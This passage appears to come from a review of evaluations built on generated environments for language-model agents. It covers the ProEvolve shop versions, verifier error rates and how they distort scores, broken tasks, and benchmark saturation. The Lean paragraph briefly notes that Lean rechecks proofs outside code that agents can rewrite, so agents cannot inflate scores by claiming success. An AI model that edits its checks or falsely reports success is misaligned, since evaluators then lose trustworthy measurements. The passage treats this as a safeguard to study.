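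Wang, Tong and colleagues measure how informative a task is by 4p(1−p), or four times its learnability, where p is its average score over all five agents. This measure rose by 20.8 points to 69.7 out of 100. But a task on which every agent earns exactly half the credit gets the maximum value, although it doesn't separate them. The researchers acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture differences between agents, and point instead to larger differences within individual programs, which the overall scores hide.

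### A shop whose tools come and go

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProEvolve, which changes an environment according to a plan rather than in response to an agent's success. It represents an online shop as a graph whose nodes are pieces of data, such as a customer number or an order. The arrows between nodes include the tools that lead from one piece of data to another.

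A language model first plans a new capability, such as paying in instalments, then a shortcut, such as a tool that goes straight from a customer to their past purchases, and finally the removal of some tools or data. The system writes the code for each new version and tests it. Across the shop versions, 90.8% of the tests passed, and 96.0% of versions had no failure that pointed to a real fault in a tool. To make a task, the program picks a connected part of the graph, fills in the necessary data and records which facts the agent must obtain at each stage. The agent gets credit for obtaining those facts, whichever tools it uses.

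GPT-5 completed 56% of task stages in the original shop, 65% after the addition, 77% after the shortcut and 45% after the removal. Li, Xie and colleagues treat these changes as separate measures of how agents cope with growth, shortcuts and lost tools. Linked versions allow a closer comparison than unrelated environments, but the edits accumulate, so the 77% reflects both the addition and the shortcut. The program also draws new tasks from each version, so part of any change in score may come from the tasks. Scoring by facts makes it possible to run the same tasks on two versions, wherever both still allow them, which would remove that doubt.

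### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers make enough mistakes to affect these scores. Human judges agreed with the verifiers in the rewritten desktop tasks on 84.0% of 400 attempts by one agent, Kimi-K2.6. Dong and colleagues audited 150 attempts that five established benchmarks had recorded as failures, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), so the problem isn't specific to generated tasks. In 16 cases the agent had done the task. In seven, the task was broken; one required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The audit included no recorded successes, so it doesn't show how often verifiers accept failed attempts.

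The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose a verifier rejects a share a of correct solutions and accepts a share b of failures. An agent whose true success rate is p will then score

b + (1 − a − b) × p.

If a grader marks 16% of correct solutions as wrong and 16% of wrong solutions as correct, a perfect agent scores 84% and an agent that always fails scores 16%. A true difference of 10 points between two agents shrinks to 6.8. Scores can therefore stop rising well below 100% even when the agents have mastered the tasks.

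A generator that favors difficult tasks makes the problem worse. Suppose the verifiers for 5% of tasks reject every solution, and the agent solves 90% of the rest. Broken tasks then make up 34% of the tasks it fails. Once it solves 98% of the rest, they make up 72%. These tasks resemble the impossible mazes that PAIRED was designed to avoid, but a route-finding program can detect an impossible maze, and there is usually no equivalent check for a broken task. Selecting by learnability would drop tasks that no solution can pass, but it would keep tasks whose verifiers accept answers at random, just as it keeps mazes where the student can only guess.

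A task can also be faulty when its verifier works correctly, because an earlier check missed the fault. *SimWorld Studio* checks that a route to the target exists. In an experiment without adaptation, routes can be up to 20 metres long, but the agent moves 0.25 metres per step and has 40 steps. If the published limits are right, the agent can't complete any route longer than about 11 metres, even though every route passed the check.

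Lean is the strongest verifier in these studies. The proof system rechecks every proof outside the code that agents can rewrite, so an agent can't raise its score merely by claiming success. It also rejects the placeholders that Lean allows for missing steps. But Lean only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, so it would not catch a mistake in translating the original problem into Lean.

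### Saturation without an adapting generator

As with the 2021 mazes, a test for language-model agents can saturate even if no generator adapts to the agent. Li, Wu and colleagues cite Goedel-Architect, a 2026 proof system that solves 242 of the 244 miniF2F test problems (99.2%). Its designers built a fixed workflow around a fixed prover, and no benchmark changed in response to its success.

The test can detect almost no further improvement in a system like this. It still works well for the evolved agents, because their best success rate, 45.1%, is close to 50%, where a test is most sensitive.

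### What only one study has tried

The two training studies give some support to two older findings. In both, tasks that were adjusted to the agent's success gave better results than a fixed level or a fixed set, and an unchanged test allowed a comparison that the training scores could not provide. But there is only one study of each setting, and neither reports a result for tasks chosen at random, so it is still unclear how much the adaptation itself contributed.

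The studies do not test for the coverage problem, in which a generator teaches the agent a skill that the fixed test leaves out. Li, Jin and colleagues note that researchers have good methods for checking whether generated environments are correct but have done much less work on measuring their diversity, complexity and realism. Without such measures, it is hard to tell which skills generated tasks have come to include.

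The Lean study could test for this problem with little extra work by running the agents from generations 2 and 15 on both the first and last versions of the 76-problem benchmark. On the unchanged test, the later agent leads by 6 points. If it led by 20 or 30 points on the last version, the unchanged test would be failing to measure much of what the agent had learned.
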